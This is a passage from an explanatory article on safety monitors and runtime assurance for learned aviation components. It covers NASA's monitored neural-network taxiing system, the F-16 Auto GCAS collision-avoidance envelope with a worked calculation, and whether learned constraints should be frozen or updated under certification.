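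Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without the neural network. One integrates the velocity from GPS, another detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third integrates acceleration measurements twice. The system uses GPS by default, switches to image processing if GPS is missing or less accurate, and uses acceleration only when neither is available. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimated position by 18 m within a minute, so the third monitor can replace the other two only briefly.

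A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to choose whether the aircraft continues at normal speed, slows down or halts. It considers both the aircraft's present position and where it would stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so slowing down can make a full stop unnecessary. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. This monitor helps decide when the aircraft may resume after an intervention, so an error in its check could let the aircraft resume too early unless another monitor stops it again.

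From formal specifications, the team generated the contingency manager and the program that selects a monitor, along with proofs that both are correct. It also verified assume-guarantee contracts between the components and used the Resolute tool to assemble the safety argument. These results give a certifier much of the chain that the neural network lacks, because the requirements, code and proofs all concern conventional components.

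To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then taxied the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and taxied it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how often the monitors miss dangers or raise false alarms, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

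Cofer also asks whether monitors and fallbacks can always be easier to verify than the learned component. They can be for taxiing, because GPS measures the quantity the safety requirement refers to, but probably not when they must tell obstacles from snowfall, as Jackson and colleagues argued.

### An envelope in service

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

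Engineers derived its limits from models of the aircraft's motion and refined them in simulations and flight tests. A simplified calculation resembles the braking formula. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45 degrees at a constant 200 m/s and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 200 × sin 45° = 141 m in that second. It then pulls up at 5 g, which leaves at least 4 g to bend its path upwards after gravity has taken its share. The path is then a curve with a radius of at most

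r = v²/(4g) = 200²/39.2 = 1,020 m,

and the aircraft loses up to r(1 − cos 45°) = 299 m more before it is level. The system must therefore act at least 440 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measurements. An engineer can measure every number in this calculation, and a certifier can repeat it.

The designers ranked their aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that often interrupted low flying. In 2016 the system recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic enforcer can be useful, but a count of rescues does not include the dangers it missed.

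No safety envelope in service is publicly known to have been learned from data, though one may exist, since companies that run self-driving cars publish few details of their runtime checks. Auto GCAS is therefore evidence for safety envelopes in general, but only weak evidence for learned ones.

### Whether to freeze a learned constraint

Regulators mostly want learned components to stay fixed after approval. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed within a defined operational design domain. The FAA also plans to start with models that no longer learn in operation. The argument is that test results apply to the version tested. Under EASA's guidance, even moving an unchanged model to different hardware requires an analysis of which evidence remains valid.

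A frozen constraint can become outdated, however. If NASA's researchers retrained their network to cope with afternoon shadows, the 14:30 limit would be too strict, and the old map of sensitive areas on the lens might be too strict in some places and unsound in others. Freezing the constraint makes sense only if engineers also freeze whatever it describes, or repeat the analysis after every change.

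Designers can also keep the learned constraint outside the certified part and let it only add restrictions. For example, a car could keep the braking formula as its certified envelope while a learned rule reduces the speed when the camera image looks unusual. If the rule is wrong, the car drives more slowly than necessary, but the formula still applies. The learned rule must never be able to block the fallback, and the restrictions it adds must be harmless, which rules out an unnecessary stop on a runway.

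Certifiers also cannot count a learned rule's advice as protection. If only the learned rule detects dirt on the lens, the certified envelope does not protect against dirt. Advice is therefore most useful where a conventional envelope is already sound and the learned rule makes interventions earlier or gentler. Advice cannot loosen the envelope, because that would overrule the certified constraint.

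Supporters of updating want the constraint to follow changing conditions. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes assuring safety continuously across a system's life cycle, and the indicators in UL 4600 serve a similar purpose. The safety case must then justify the update procedure instead of one version of the constraint. It must specify which data may change the constraint, which checks a new version must pass, and how operators can return to the old one.

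How much a certifier can approve in advance depends on what an update may change. In the train shield by Feng and colleagues, new measurements change only the parameter bounds in a formula that experts have already proved. A certifier could approve the formula, the proof and the rules for learning the bounds before the train enters service. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, produces a new function, and tests of the old function are weak evidence about the new one. Each version would need its own proof or a new set of tests.

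Updating the constraint also conflicts with a main attraction of runtime assurance, which is that developers could change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. Cofer explains that the ASTM committee wants the FAA to allow this. Doing so is reasonable while the monitor stays the same, but if the monitor's constraint changes too, something else has to stay fixed, such as a verified program that rejects every update it cannot prove sound.
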